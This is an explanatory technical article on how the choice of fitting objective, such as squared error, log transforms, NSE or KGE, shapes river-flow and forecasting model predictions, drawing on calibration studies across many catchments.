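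In *Duan smearing for retransformation*, a post on a mailing list for users of the statistics package Stata, Deb (2010) recommends using a generalised linear model with a log link to avoid the conversion. This model describes the logarithm of the mean, whereas a regression on logged data describes the mean of the logarithm. The prediction still has the form *z* = *e*^(*a* + *x*), but the modeller compares *z* with *y* in the original units. In the artificial example this gives *a* = 0.25, and the long-run mean is correct without multiplying by a factor.

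A modeller can also reduce the influence of large values while still estimating the mean. QLIKE, the measure based on the ratio *y*/*z*, is consistent for the mean, and for small errors it is about half of (*z* − *y*)²/*y*². It therefore weights high and low values much as a logarithm does. Fitting the example with QLIKE also gives *a* = 0.25. Fitting a generalised linear model that assumes a gamma distribution, a common choice for skewed data, minimises the same quantity.

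Still, a log fit can improve accuracy in the original units if it makes the relationship easier to learn. Nuvts and Davis (2025), in *The When and How of Target Variable Transformations*, fitted four kinds of machine-learning model to ten public data sets, with and without a transformation. They converted the predictions back with no bias correction and compared the squared errors. The logarithm lowered the median relative squared error by 5 to 50 per cent for two kinds of linear regression and for support vector regression. It raised the error by 1 per cent for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can follow curved relationships without a transformation.

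Six of these ten data sets were only mildly skewed, with a skewness coefficient below 0.6, compared with 6.2 in the artificial example. When the data are more skewed, the gain from having a relationship that is easier to fit may not outweigh the loss of accuracy in the mean.

### Zeros and the added constant

The logarithm and the reciprocal are undefined at zero, so neither can be used on days without flow, though the square root can. Some modellers drop those days, which removes the evidence about when the river dries up. Others add a small constant to every prediction and observation before transforming them.

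The size of the constant determines how much a dry day counts. Suppose a river has a mean flow of 10 and a model predicts 0.1 on a day with no flow. With a constant of 0.1, the squared log error is (ln 2)² = 0.48, the same as for predicting half of a large flood. With a constant of 0.001, it is (ln 101)² = 21.3, or 44 times as much. Fitting with the smaller constant might make flood predictions much worse to remove a predicted trickle on dry days.

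Santos, Thirel and Perrin (2018), in *Pitfalls in using log-transformed flows within the KGE criterion*, cite earlier advice to add a constant equal to one hundredth of the mean observed flow before taking logarithms. In the study behind that advice, the NSE on logarithms became less sensitive to the constant as it shrank towards that size. The score could be more sensitive for a river that is dry for much of the year, so a modeller should repeat the fit with another constant before relying on it.

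### Units and the KGE on logarithms

Converting flows from cubic metres per second to litres per second multiplies them by 1,000, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to their logarithms. This constant cancels in the NSE, which depends on differences between logarithms and on their variance. The KGE includes the ratio of the mean prediction to the mean observation, and adding 6.9 to both means changes that ratio.

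The table gives both scores for the five-day river. The last row expresses the flow as a depth of water over an assumed catchment of 200 square kilometres.

| Units | KGE on logs, Model A | KGE on logs, Model B | NSE on logs, Model A | NSE on logs, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic metres per second | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Litres per second | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Millimetres per day | −9.70 | −2.04 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

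The predictions are the same in every row. In millimetres per day, the observed logarithms happen to average 0.03, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio of the means 11.7 for Model A and −2.0 for Model B.

Santos and colleagues found these effects on 240 French catchments. They calibrated GR4J on plain flows from 2005 to 2009 with a variant of the KGE, and scored its predictions for the next four years on several scales. The catchments with strongly negative scores on logarithms had a mean log flow close to zero, and their scores on plain flows were unremarkable. Converting the flows to litres generally raised the log scores. The log scores also varied erratically with the constant added to deal with zero flows, with no trend as the constant shrank.

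Santos and colleagues advise against computing the KGE on logarithms at all. Irstea, the French research institute where they worked, added the same advice to the documentation of airGR, the software that runs GR4J. As a substitute they suggest a modified Box-Cox transformation:

*g*(*y*) = (*y*^*λ* − (0.01*m*)^*λ*) / *λ*

where *m* is the mean observed flow. The usual Box-Cox formula has 1 in place of (0.01*m*)^*λ*, and this fixed number is what makes the KGE depend on the units. The modified version accepts zeros and gives the same KGE in any units, though the variant of the KGE that they tested can still become unstable for some average flows. With squared error the subtracted term cancels, so a Box-Cox fit is the same as a fit on the power *λ*.

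Hydrologists use the ratio of the means in the KGE to check the total volume of water. On transformed flows that check is no longer reliable, even when the KGE is stable, because a model can match the mean square root of the flow and still get the volume wrong.

### Eleven transformations on 325 French catchments

The trial on the Fecht was part of an experiment in which Thirel and colleagues calibrated GR4J on 325 French catchments. They fitted the model with each of 11 transformations, using the NSE as the objective and flows from 1985 to 1995, then ran each fitted model on the following ten years. For every day they ranked the 11 predictions by absolute error, from 1 for the closest to 11 for the furthest, and averaged the ranks over the whole range of flows. If the transformations made no difference, every average would be 6.

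| Scale used for fitting | Average rank, 1985–1995 | Average rank, 1995–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 7.49 | 7.44 |
| Plain flow | 6.24 | 6.19 |
| Square root | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| Box-Cox, *λ* = 0.25 | 5.25 | 5.16 |
| Power 0.2 | 5.23 | 5.16 |
| Logarithm | 5.30 | 5.29 |
| Reciprocal of the square root | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| Reciprocal | 6.39 | 6.45 |
| Reciprocal of the square | 7.08 | 7.16 |
| Average of the scores on plain flow and logarithm | 5.59 | 5.59 |
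| Average of the scores on plain flow and reciprocal | 6.12 | 6.26 |

The mild transformations did best overall. Untransformed flow, still the most common choice, ranked below the midpoint overall but did better at high flows. As expected, the transformation with the best average rank over the fitting period changed with the size of the flow, from the reciprocal of squared flow at the very lowest flows, through the logarithm, to untransformed flow at the highest.

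In the later decade, the extreme transformations lost their advantage. The logarithm and the power 0.2 had the best average ranks at the lowest flows, ahead of the reciprocals that hydrologists use to target those flows. Neither the square nor its reciprocal came first on average at any level of flow. Thirel and colleagues suggest this is because an extreme transformation makes the fit depend on very few days. They had found the same concentration when they calculated how much of the total squared error came from the worst days.

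The ranking method probably helped the logarithm. In the artificial example, the log fit predicts the conditional median, which is closer to the outcome than the conditional mean on 57 per cent of days. The log fit would therefore have the better average rank, although its total is 22 per cent too low. The average also counts every day equally, so the few days with high flows have little effect on it. A reservoir manager, who needs the volume, shouldn't conclude from these ranks that the power 0.2 is a better objective than plain flow.

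Thirel and colleagues chose ranks because errors differ greatly in size between rivers and between low and high flows. Their earlier analysis of the errors themselves showed a similar overall pattern, but the very large errors of one or two transformations hid the differences among the rest. The results also changed little when they used the KGE and left out the log-based scales, or when they used GR6J, a version of the model with two more parameters for low flows. These models are closely related, so experiments that compare the NSE on logarithms with other objectives across 47 models are a wider test.

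They also looked for a way to choose a transformation from a catchment's properties. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with the share of the flow that comes from slow sources such as groundwater. Where that share was high, fits that emphasise low flows tended to rank better, but they judged the correlation too weak to support a rule.

### High flows after fitting the KGE on logarithms

Santos and colleagues advise against computing the KGE on logarithms of flow, but Jawad, Gupta and colleagues tried it in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (April 2026). They fitted a model with 111 parameters and five water stores to US catchments, using 12 of 20 years of daily flows. They fitted it once on plain flows and once on logarithms, both times with a rescaled KGE that has the same best parameters as the original. They then sorted the predicted and observed flows by size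 and compared them.

Jawad and colleagues present five catchments in detail, one from each of five types of climate and runoff. The log fit systematically underestimated the highest flows in all five, while fitting on plain flows clearly tended to underestimate low flows. They show the shortfall in graphs but do not give its size. They measured flow in millimetres per day, and because the KGE on logarithms depends on the units, the same experiment in litres per second might have led to somewhat different parameters.

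The 22 per cent calculation does not directly explain this result, because it applies to squared error, while the KGE also rewards matching the spread of the logarithms. The weighting is a more likely cause, since an error of a fifth in a flood counts no more on the log scale than an error of a fifth in a low summer flow.

Jawad and colleagues propose another way to reproduce both low and high flows well. They divide the record into 30-day sections and replace the KGE's comparison of overall means with the average squared relative error of the section means. They also measure the model's variability and timing relative to these section means. A dry month then matters as much as a wet one, but large flows keep their usual influence within each month. Models fitted this way reproduced low flows much better than those fitted with the ordinary KGE and high flows about as well, though slightly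 worse at the very highest flows in a few catchments. Their ordinary KGE scores hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

When Jawad and colleagues shortened the sections to one day, the models underestimated high flows in all five catchments. With one-day sections, the term for the means becomes the average squared percentage error of the daily flows, which favours low predictions. Combining 30-day sections with logarithms also failed, because the mean logarithm over a section often came close to zero in dry periods, and dividing by it made the fitting unstable in some catchments.

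## Matching each value or matching the overall variability

A model fitted to plain flows with squared error gets the long-run mean right, but its predictions vary less than the flows do, so an engineer who counted floods in them would find too few. In the artificial example, the standard deviation is 2.16 for the observed values and 1.33 for the conditional means.

A flood of uncertain timing shows why. Suppose a river normally carries 1 cubic metre per second, and a one-day flood of 13 will come on either Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability. A model that predicts the flood for Tuesday is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it misses by 12 on both days, for a total squared error of 288, so its expected total is 144. A model that predicts 7 for both days always misses by 6 twice, for a total of 72. Squared error therefore favours predicting 7 for both days, although the river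 will not carry 7 on either day.

When a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, it is counted as wrong both where the storm happened and where it was predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes how it leads machine-learning weather models to produce maps that are too smooth and storms that are too weak.

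### Splitting the mean squared error

Gupta and colleagues split the MSE into parts that show how much of the error comes from the mean, the variability and the correlation. Write μ(*z*) and σ(*z*) for the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and μ(*y*) and σ(*y*) for those of the observations. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors:

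MSE = [μ(*z*) − μ(*y*)]² + variance of (*z* − *y*)

The variance of a difference depends on the correlation *r*:

variance of (*z* − *y*) = σ(*z*)² + σ(*y*)² − 2*r* σ(*z*) σ(*y*)

Adding and subtracting 2σ(*z*)σ(*y*) gives

MSE = [μ(*z*) − μ(*y*)]² + [σ(*z*) − σ(*y*)]² + 2 σ(*z*) σ(*y*) (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the two models of the five-day river.

| | From the means | From the standard deviations | From the correlation | MSE |
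|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3.81 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 3.81 | 0.19 | 5 |

Each of Model B's predictions is 1 lower than Model A's, so the models have the same standard deviation and the same correlation with the observations, 0.99. Most of the error in both comes from underpredicting the flood, which makes the predictions vary too little.

Putting this into the formula for the NSE gives, with *α* for the variability ratio:

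NSE = 2*αr* − *α*² − [(μ(*z*) − μ(*y*)) / σ(*y*)]²

The last term measures the error in the mean in units of the flow's standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues warn that this gives the error little weight on a highly variable river, so a fit with a high NSE may still get the volume of water badly wrong. Model B predicts a quarter too little water over the five days, which lowers its NSE by only 0.05. A model with the same shortfall but perfect correlation and variability would have an NSE of 0.95 and a KGE of 0.75, because the KGE uses the ratio of the means.

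Gupta and colleagues designed the KGE to illustrate these problems and did not present it as the best possible score. They weighted its three comparisons equally but also gave a version with adjustable weights. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* (2021) argues that composite scores in general are subjective, and hard to interpret even when their parts are clear. It recommends reporting the parts of the MSE separately instead, and demonstrates this with three river-flow models at 1,021 gauges in the United States.

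### Why the best predictions vary less than the data

Suppose the means are equal and the correlation is fixed. The part of the MSE that depends on the variability of the predictions is then

σ(*z*)² − 2*r* σ(*z*) σ(*y*)

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

2σ(*z*) − 2*r* σ(*y*) = 0

σ(*z*) / σ(*y*) = *r*

The MSE is lowest when the variability ratio equals the correlation. At that point the MSE is (1 − *r*²) times the variance of the observations, and the NSE is *r*². An imperfect model has a correlation below 1, so the predictions that minimize its MSE vary less than the observations.

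The table shows what happens when an analyst stretches or shrinks a set of predictions around their mean. The predictions have the correct mean and a correlation of 0.8 with the observed values.

| Variability ratio | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Predictions with exactly the right variability have the same NSE as predictions with only 60 per cent of that variability.

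Shrinking the predictions too far increases squared error, however. Model A has a correlation of 0.99 but a variability ratio of only 0.57. Stretching its predictions around their mean until the ratio is 0.99 reduces the MSE from 4 to 0.32. A modeller can check for this fault by comparing the two numbers. If the variability ratio is well below the correlation, the predictions vary too little even to minimise squared error.

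The derivation uses only means, standard deviations and correlations, so it holds for symmetrical as well as skewed data. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. Their forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks were almost flat because so little of a stock's return is predictable. The problem largely disappeared when they forecast the same stocks' trading volume, which is easier to predict.

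Wan and colleagues also trained models to maximize the correlation between forecasts and returns across the stocks. These models ranked the stocks better, but their forecasts varied more than 20 times as much as the returns, because correlation does not depend on scale. Low predictability explains why the original forecasts were flat, but not why they ranked the stocks poorly. Wan and colleagues attribute the poor ranking partly to objectives that score each stock separately.

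The information in the inputs limits how closely predictions can correlate with the outcomes. In the artificial example, the variance of the conditional mean is 1.76 and that of the outcomes is 4.67, so 38 per cent of the variance in the outcomes is predictable from *x*. The highest correlation that any prediction based on *x* can have is the square root of that share, 0.61. No such prediction can have an NSE above 0.38 or a KGE above 0.61.

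Half of the variance of ln *y* is predictable, but less than half of the variance of *y* is. The unpredictable part multiplies the flow, so its errors are largest when the flow is high.

A larger model or a better optimiser cannot remove this limit. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) proves that when the inputs leave enough uncertainty, no model that gives one fixed prediction for each input can both minimise the MSE and reproduce the overall distribution of the data. More informative inputs can reduce the conflict between these two aims. If *x* accounted for 80 per cent of the variance of ln *y* instead of half, the variability ratio of the conditional mean would rise from 0.61 to 0.84.

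### Fitting a straight line with the KGE

Tyralis and Papacharalampous worked out exactly what changes when an analyst fits a linear model by maximising the KGE instead of minimising squared error. The model's prediction is a constant plus each input multiplied by a slope. Changing the constant changes the mean of the predictions but not their variability or their correlation with the observations. Multiplying all the slopes by the same positive number changes the variability but not the correlation, and the constant can offset any change in the mean.

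The analyst can therefore satisfy the three parts of the KGE one at a time. Ordinary least squares already gives the slopes with the highest correlation. Multiplying them by

σ(*y*) / σ(least-squares predictions) = 1/*r*

restores the observed variability, and adjusting the constant restores the mean. The resulting predictions have the same mean and the same correlation as the least-squares predictions, but all of the observed variance.

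| | Least squares | Maximum KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Variability ratio | *r* | 1 |
| MSE divided by the variance of the observations | 1 − *r*² | 2(1 − *r*) |
| NSE | *r*² | 2*r* − 1 |
| KGE | 1 − √2(1 − *r*) | *r* |

The least-squares fit has the higher NSE by (1 − *r*)², and the KGE fit has the higher KGE by about 0.41(1 − *r*). No fit maximises both scores unless the correlation is perfect. Both gaps shrink as *r* approaches 1, so the two calibrations gave nearly the same flows at Plynlimon, where the model fitted closely.

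When the correlation between input and outcome is low, least squares and KGE give predictions with very different variances. Tyralis and Papacharalampous simulated a million outcomes from a straight line with a slope of 0.6, plus noise with a variance of 4. The correlation was 0.29. The least-squares predictions had a variance of 0.36, while the KGE predictions had a variance of 4.36, the same as the outcomes. Another million simulated outcomes gave almost the same result.

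To reach that variance, the KGE fit raises the slope from 0.6 to about 2.1. An analyst who used this slope to estimate how much the outcome changes with the input would get more than three times the true effect. The fit's NSE is −0.43, so its predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. A KGE fit does worse than the mean whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

If the inputs are uncorrelated with the outcome, least squares predicts the constant mean, which has a KGE of −0.41 if *r* is taken as 0. Predictions that vary as much as the data but are uncorrelated with it score higher, with a KGE of 0. With one input, a rising line and a falling line that vary this much score equally well, although neither helps predict the outcome. Both lines have twice the MSE of the constant mean.

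Tyralis and Papacharalampous also fitted straight lines to ten French rivers, predicting each day's flow from the flow on the previous one or two days. Over the ten years used for fitting, the least-squares line had the higher NSE on every river and the KGE line had the higher KGE. The pattern was similar over the following decade, with slight changes in ranking that they attribute to chance. They do not recommend one score over the other, because the choice depends on whether the user needs to match the variability of the data or minimize the squared error.

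### Mean, median and stretched predictions

In the artificial example, the conditional mean is *e*^(0.25 + *x*) and the conditional median is *e*^*x*. Stretching the conditional mean around its average of 1.65 by a factor of 1/0.61, or 1.63, gives it the same variance as the observed data.

Multiplying the predicted logarithm by √2 gives a curved alternative, *z* = *e*^(√2*x*). Since *x* has a variance of ½, the logarithm of *z* has a variance of 1, and the predictions have exactly the same distribution as the observations.

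| Prediction | Mean | Variability ratio | Correlation | MSE | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.91 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Stretched conditional mean | 1.65 | 1 | 0.61 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Conditional median | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 3.13 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Curved stretch | 1.65 | 1 | 0.60 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The conditional mean has the best NSE and the stretched conditional mean has the best KGE, yet both contain the same information about *x*, because an analyst can convert either into the other using only the mean and the stretching factor. The difference in their scores therefore doesn't show which model represents the river better.

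The median has the lowest KGE because it is 22 per cent too low on average and also varies the least. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor below 1 lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, so the shortfall counts twice in the KGE. A modified version from 2012 avoids this by comparing the standard deviation divided by the mean. It would give the median 0.41 instead of 0.31 and leave the KGE of the other three predictions unchanged. *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning model for forecasting river flow, reports this version alongside the NSE.

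The next table compares the distributions of the predictions with that of the observations.

| | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.10 | 1 | 10.2 | 0% |
| Conditional mean | 0.25 | 1.28 | 6.7 | 0% |
| Stretched conditional mean | −0.63 | 1.06 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Conditional median | 0.19 | 1 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Curved stretch | 0.10 | 1 | 10.2 | 0% |

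Stretching the predictions brings their 99th percentile close to the observed one, which is a large improvement for someone who needs to know how often a river floods. The observed flow exceeds 10 on about 3.9 days a year, compared with 0.7 days for the conditional mean and 3.4 for the stretched predictions.

The conditional mean is a better guide than the stretched prediction for someone who must act on today's forecast. When the stretched prediction is 9.8, the outcomes average only 6.7, so a flood warning based on it would usually exaggerate the danger. Stretching also doesn't ensure high predictions fall on the right days. On days when the observed flow is 10.2, the stretched prediction still averages only 6.5, compared with 4.7 for the conditional mean.

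Gupta and colleagues describe the same difference with two regression lines. The line fitted to observed flows plotted against predicted flows has a slope of *r*/*α*, and swapping the axes gives a slope of *rα*. When *α* equals *r*, as squared error favours, the slopes are 1 and *r*². The flows observed when the model makes a given prediction then match that prediction on average, but the model's predictions for a flood of a given size are too low on average.

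Gupta and colleagues used the NSE to calibrate a model of the Pitten, an Austrian river. The slopes were 0.96 and 0.77, and the model tended to underestimate flows above 10 cubic metres per second. When *α* is 1, the ideal value under the KGE, both slopes equal *r*, so the model still tends to underestimate floods, though by less. Gupta and colleagues call this tendency probably the most problematic feature of the KGE.

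### What skew adds

Predictions of symmetrical data also lose variance, but equally at both ends. If the data and the predictions both follow a bell curve, the predicted 1st and 99th percentiles are equally far from their true values, and stretching the predictions by a single factor corrects both.

In the skewed example, nearly all of the lost variability is in the peaks. The 99th percentile of the conditional mean is 3.6 too low, while the 1st percentile is 0.15 too high. A factor large enough to repair the peaks raises the 99th percentile by 3.1 and lowers the 1st by 0.88, almost six times the correction needed. It also makes 16 per cent of the predictions negative, which is impossible for river flow, rainfall or sales. Resetting them to zero would raise the mean by 3 per cent and, for a river, predict no flow on about one day in six.

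The KGE does not reflect this damage. The linear stretch scores slightly higher than the curved one, 0.61 against 0.60, although the curved predictions are never negative and match every percentile. The score depends on the distribution only through its mean and standard deviation, and for skewed data the standard deviation depends mostly on the peaks.

Switching from squared error to absolute error does not restore the lost variance. Wan and colleagues point out that the switch changes nothing when the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically. In the skewed example, it loses even more variance, reducing the variability ratio from 0.61 to 0.48.

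*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on repairing damaged images, proves that restoring the whole distribution never requires more than twice the lowest possible MSE. Here, the curved stretch has an MSE 29 per cent above the minimum, which is the lowest MSE possible for predictions with the observed distribution. Drawing each prediction at random from the outcomes that remain possible would also restore the distribution, but with exactly twice the minimum MSE.

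### When changing the variability also changes the correlation

These calculations stretch the predictions after fitting or multiply the slopes of a straight line, which leaves the correlation unchanged or nearly unchanged. But changing a parameter in a river model usually alters both the variability and the correlation. For example, if a tank in the model drains faster, the flood peaks are higher and arrive earlier.

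Suppose a calibration gives predictions with the correct mean, a correlation of 0.8 and a variability ratio of 0.8. Its NSE is 0.64. If another set of parameters keeps the mean correct and raises the variability ratio to 1, the NSE becomes 2*r* − 1, which is higher than 0.64 when the correlation is above 0.82. The optimiser will then choose the new parameters. Minimising squared error can therefore give a nonlinear model the right variability, depending on which combinations of correlation and variability the model can produce.

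Gupta and colleagues explored these combinations by running a simple model of the Leaf River in Mississippi with random parameter values. The runs covered a large part of the theoretically possible range, which suggests that the trade-off matters for ordinary river models. The researchers then calibrated another model, with six free parameters, on five years of daily flows from 49 Austrian catchments and tested it on the next three years.

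The correlations were almost the same whether the objective was the NSE or the KGE. Fitting with the NSE generally gave a variability ratio close to the correlation, and the ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 in only 18 per cent of the catchments, compared with all of them when fitting with the KGE. In the test years, the models fitted with the NSE still tended to vary too little. Those fitted with the KGE still had a median ratio near 1, but the ratios of individual catchments became more scattered.

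These results closely resemble the linear case. After the KGE fits, the NSE was approximately 2 × KGE − 1, as the formulas for a straight line predict. But the river model gained its variability differently, as the optimiser tended to choose parameters that drained the surface and groundwater tanks faster. This made the flow rise and fall more sharply without producing negative values. In 14 of the 49 catchments, none of the six parameters changed by more than a tenth of its permitted range.

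One of the catchments, the Zaya, shows both the trade-off and the limits of the simple rule.

| Objective | Correlation | Variability ratio | Ratio of means | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 | 0.484 | 0.685 |
| KGE | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 | 0.452 | 0.732 |

The KGE fit has a correlation, variability ratio and mean ratio closer to 1, but its NSE is lower. The NSE is highest when the variability ratio equals the correlation, so the increase in that ratio from 0.871 to 1.026 lowers the NSE more than the small gain in correlation raises it.

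The NSE fit did not reach that best point either, because its variability ratio stayed well above its correlation. If a modeller shrank the KGE fit's predictions around the observed mean until the variability ratio was 0.733, the NSE would be 0.54, which is higher than the NSE fit achieved. But the output would no longer be physically consistent, because shrinking predictions after the run adds water on dry days and removes it from floods.

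Tyralis and Papacharalampous leave the general nonlinear case open. Even a straight line may have no best slope if the analyst fixes its constant in advance. In one of their examples, the KGE keeps improving as the slope approaches zero from below, but it is undefined at zero.

### Removing the reward for shrinking

Modellers can also keep the MSE and change only the part that encourages low variability. In the decomposition, the error from the correlation is

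2 σ(*z*) σ(*y*) (1 − *r*)

A model can reduce this by making σ(*z*) smaller, without predicting anything more accurately. Subich and colleagues replace the product of the standard deviations with the larger of the two variances:

2 × max[σ(*z*)², σ(*y*)²] × (1 − *r*)

Making the predictions less variable than the observations no longer helps, and it still increases the error from the standard deviations. For any fixed correlation, the best variability ratio is now 1.

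Subich and colleagues tested the change on GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather. A weather map contains features of many sizes, from pressure systems thousands of kilometres across to individual storms, and the small ones are usually harder to predict. They therefore split each map into waves of different lengths and applied the new formula to each length separately. Without this step, they warn, the model might make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones. The KGE uses a single standard deviation for the whole record, so errors of this kind can cancel out.

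A smaller version of GraphCast trained on ordinary MSE closely followed the rule for squared error. For temperature patterns about 400 kilometres long, the variability ratio stayed near the correlation after the first stage of training, and it rose as the model learned to predict the patterns better. A large neural network can adjust the strength of each pattern more freely than a river model with a few tanks.

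Subich and colleagues then retrained the full model briefly with the new formula and tested it on the weather of 2022. In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the variance in patterns about 1,250 kilometres long. The retrained model had no comparable loss at small scales, but in longer forecasts it had slightly too much variation in patterns shorter than about 160 kilometres.

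Both versions of the model placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over that summer's tropical cyclones, the original model's storms became weaker the further ahead it forecast. The retrained model kept them about as strong as they were in its training data, without losing accuracy in their positions. Those data understate the strength of cyclones compared with direct observations, and changing the objective could not correct that.

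## What calibration experiments on rivers found

To see how much the choice of objective matters on real rivers, hydrologists calibrate the same models on the same flow records several times and change only the objective. Wagener and colleagues did this with far more models than anyone before them. They calibrated 47 river models on ten catchments with eight objectives, running each combination from five random starting points, for a total of 18,800 calibrations. Then they checked how well the fitted models reproduced 15 signatures, each a summary of one aspect of a flow record, such as its 95th percentile or its total volume.

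### Forty-seven models on ten rivers

The simplest model has one tank and one parameter, and the largest has 24 parameters. Wagener and colleagues chose the rivers by sorting the catchments of the CARAVAN collection into ten groups by dryness, seasonality and share of snow, then taking the most typical catchment from each group. They fitted the models to ten years of daily flows. They kept the 500 best parameter sets for every combination of model, river and objective, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single set.

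Four of the objectives were the NSE and the KGE on untransformed flows, the NSE on the logarithms of flows, and the KGE on flows raised to the power 0.2. The other four were newer scores that resemble the KGE.

| Objective | How it differs from the KGE |
|---|---|
| Non-parametric KGE | Compares the sorted flows instead of the standard deviations, and the ranks of the days instead of their values |
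| Split KGE | Averages the KGE of the separate years, so that dry years count as much as wet ones |
| Signature-based hydrologic efficiency (SHE) | Scales the errors in the mean and the variance by those of the rainfall, and correlates ranks |
| Diagnostic efficiency | Uses relative errors, taken along the sorted flows |

The non-parametric KGE did best overall. Its variability term starts from the predicted flows, sorted by size and divided by their total. The modeller does the same with the observed flows and adds up the differences between the two lists:

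variability term = 1 − ½ × Σ |share of predicted total − share of observed total|

Models A and B of the five-day river have the same variability ratio, but the new term is 0.80 for Model A and 0.88 for Model B, which gets the low flows right. Both models rank the days correctly, so their rank correlation is 1.

Before comparing objectives, Wagener and colleagues discarded every run that scored worse than the best of 22 simple benchmarks, such as the average flow for each day of the year. On the snowiest rivers, they also discarded models without a snow routine, and only 12 of the 47 models have one. At least three models remained for every river and objective. The set of remaining models varied between objectives, so some of the differences between objectives may come from the mix of models.

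### What each objective got right

Calibrating with the KGE gave consistently good results across rivers for the total volume of water and the 95th percentile of flow. It was often worse than the other objectives for the 5th percentile and for how often the river runs low. The NSE fits usually reproduced the 5th percentile better than the KGE fits did, so these results don't support the argument some hydrologists had made that the KGE corrects the NSE's insensitivity to low flows and works well at both ends of the range.

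Models fitted with the NSE were mediocre on almost every signature, and their errors varied a lot from river to river. They usually underestimated the 95th percentile, the frequency of high flows and the flashiness of the river (how much the flow changes from day to day, relative to the total), because minimizing squared error tends to reduce the variability of the simulated flow.

Fitting to the logarithm of flow or to flow raised to the power 0.2 improved the 5th percentile but left the total volume, the high flows and the flashiness too low. The power 0.2 did better than the logarithm on many signatures. The low volumes from both agree with the earlier calculations for transformed flows, in which the mean comes out too low. But six of the eight objectives tended to lead to underestimated volume, and only the KGE and its non-parametric version mostly avoided it. Models that underestimate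 volume store or evaporate too much water, which matters if someone uses them to estimate the effects of a warmer climate.

Eight of the 15 signatures clearly depended on the objective. The table gives the objectives that suited each of them best.

| Signature | What it measures | Best objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Total runoff ratio | Share of rain and snow that leaves as river flow | Non-parametric KGE, KGE |
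| Event runoff ratio | The same share for single storms | NSE, non-parametric KGE |
| 95th percentile | Size of high flows | KGE |
| 5th percentile | Size of low flows | Diagnostic efficiency |
| Low-flow frequency | How often the flow drops below a low threshold | Diagnostic efficiency, KGE on the power 0.2 |
| Baseflow index | Share of flow from slow sources such as groundwater | Non-parametric KGE |
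| Baseflow recession | How fast that slow flow declines | Non-parametric KGE, diagnostic efficiency |
| Flashiness index | Day-to-day change in flow | Split KGE |

When Wagener and colleagues added up the errors on these eight signatures, the non-parametric KGE, the NSE and the diagnostic efficiency had the lowest totals, and the NSE on logarithms had the highest. An objective with mediocre results, like the NSE, can still have a low total if it is seldom the worst, and the NSE on logarithms was often the worst of the eight.

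These errors are relative, because Wagener and colleagues divided every error for each river and signature by the typical error of the worst objective. An objective with an error of 1 is the worst of the eight on that river, whether it missed by 2 per cent or by 60. An engineer can use the ranking to choose an objective but can't tell from it how many cubic metres of error the choice would avoid.

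### Why some variability signatures hardly changed

Several of the other seven signatures describe variability: the slope of the flow-duration curve (a plot of the flows sorted by size), a variability index, and the frequency of high flows. These did not count as sensitive to the choice of objective, although one would expect a strong response from the way the NSE and the KGE are calculated. This is partly because of the statistical test. Wagener and colleagues compared the objectives two at a time, which gives 28 pairs, and counted a signature as sensitive if at least 40 per cent of the pairs differed significantly across the ten rivers. At least 12 pairs therefore had to differ, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

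This test looks for a shift in the same direction on most rivers. The objectives gave different values for the variability index and the duration of low flows, but the objective that gave a higher value on one river often gave a lower value on the next. With only ten rivers (nine for the slope, because one Australian river was dry too often to have one), the test can easily miss an effect of this kind. It found no objective that consistently raised or lowered these signatures, but this does not show that the objective made no difference.

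The slope of the flow-duration curve covers only the middle third of the flows, so it ignores the peaks, unlike the standard deviation. Hydrologists usually compute it from the logarithms of the flows, so multiplying every flow by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In the artificial example, the 66th percentile of the outcomes is 2.3 times the 33rd. The ratio is 1.8 both for a model fitted with squared error and for one fitted with squared log error, although the second model's total is 22 per cent lower. Wagener and colleagues similarly warn that a model can match the slope well while its flows are systematically too low.

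None of these objectives seems to help a model reproduce two more signatures. The date by which half the year's water has passed depends mainly on the climate. Rising limb density describes how quickly the flow climbs during a storm, and none of the models simulated it well under any objective. A modeller who needs either signature should look at the model or the rainfall data before trying another objective.

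### The river, the objective and the model

Wagener and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each signature from the names of the river, the objective and the model. To compare the influence of these three inputs, they shuffled one at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

The value of a signature depended most on the river, which is unsurprising because the rivers were chosen to be different. The error in a signature depended much less on the river and much more on the objective, especially for total volume, storm runoff and high flows. The objective usually had more influence than the model structure. The structure became more important for low flows and baseflow, as one would expect if a model needs the right kind of groundwater tank to reproduce them.

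That ranking is specific to this experiment. The random forest had 47 models to distinguish but only eight objectives and ten rivers, and differences in the number of categories can affect the importance scores. Discarding the poor runs beforehand probably also made the models look more alike than they are.

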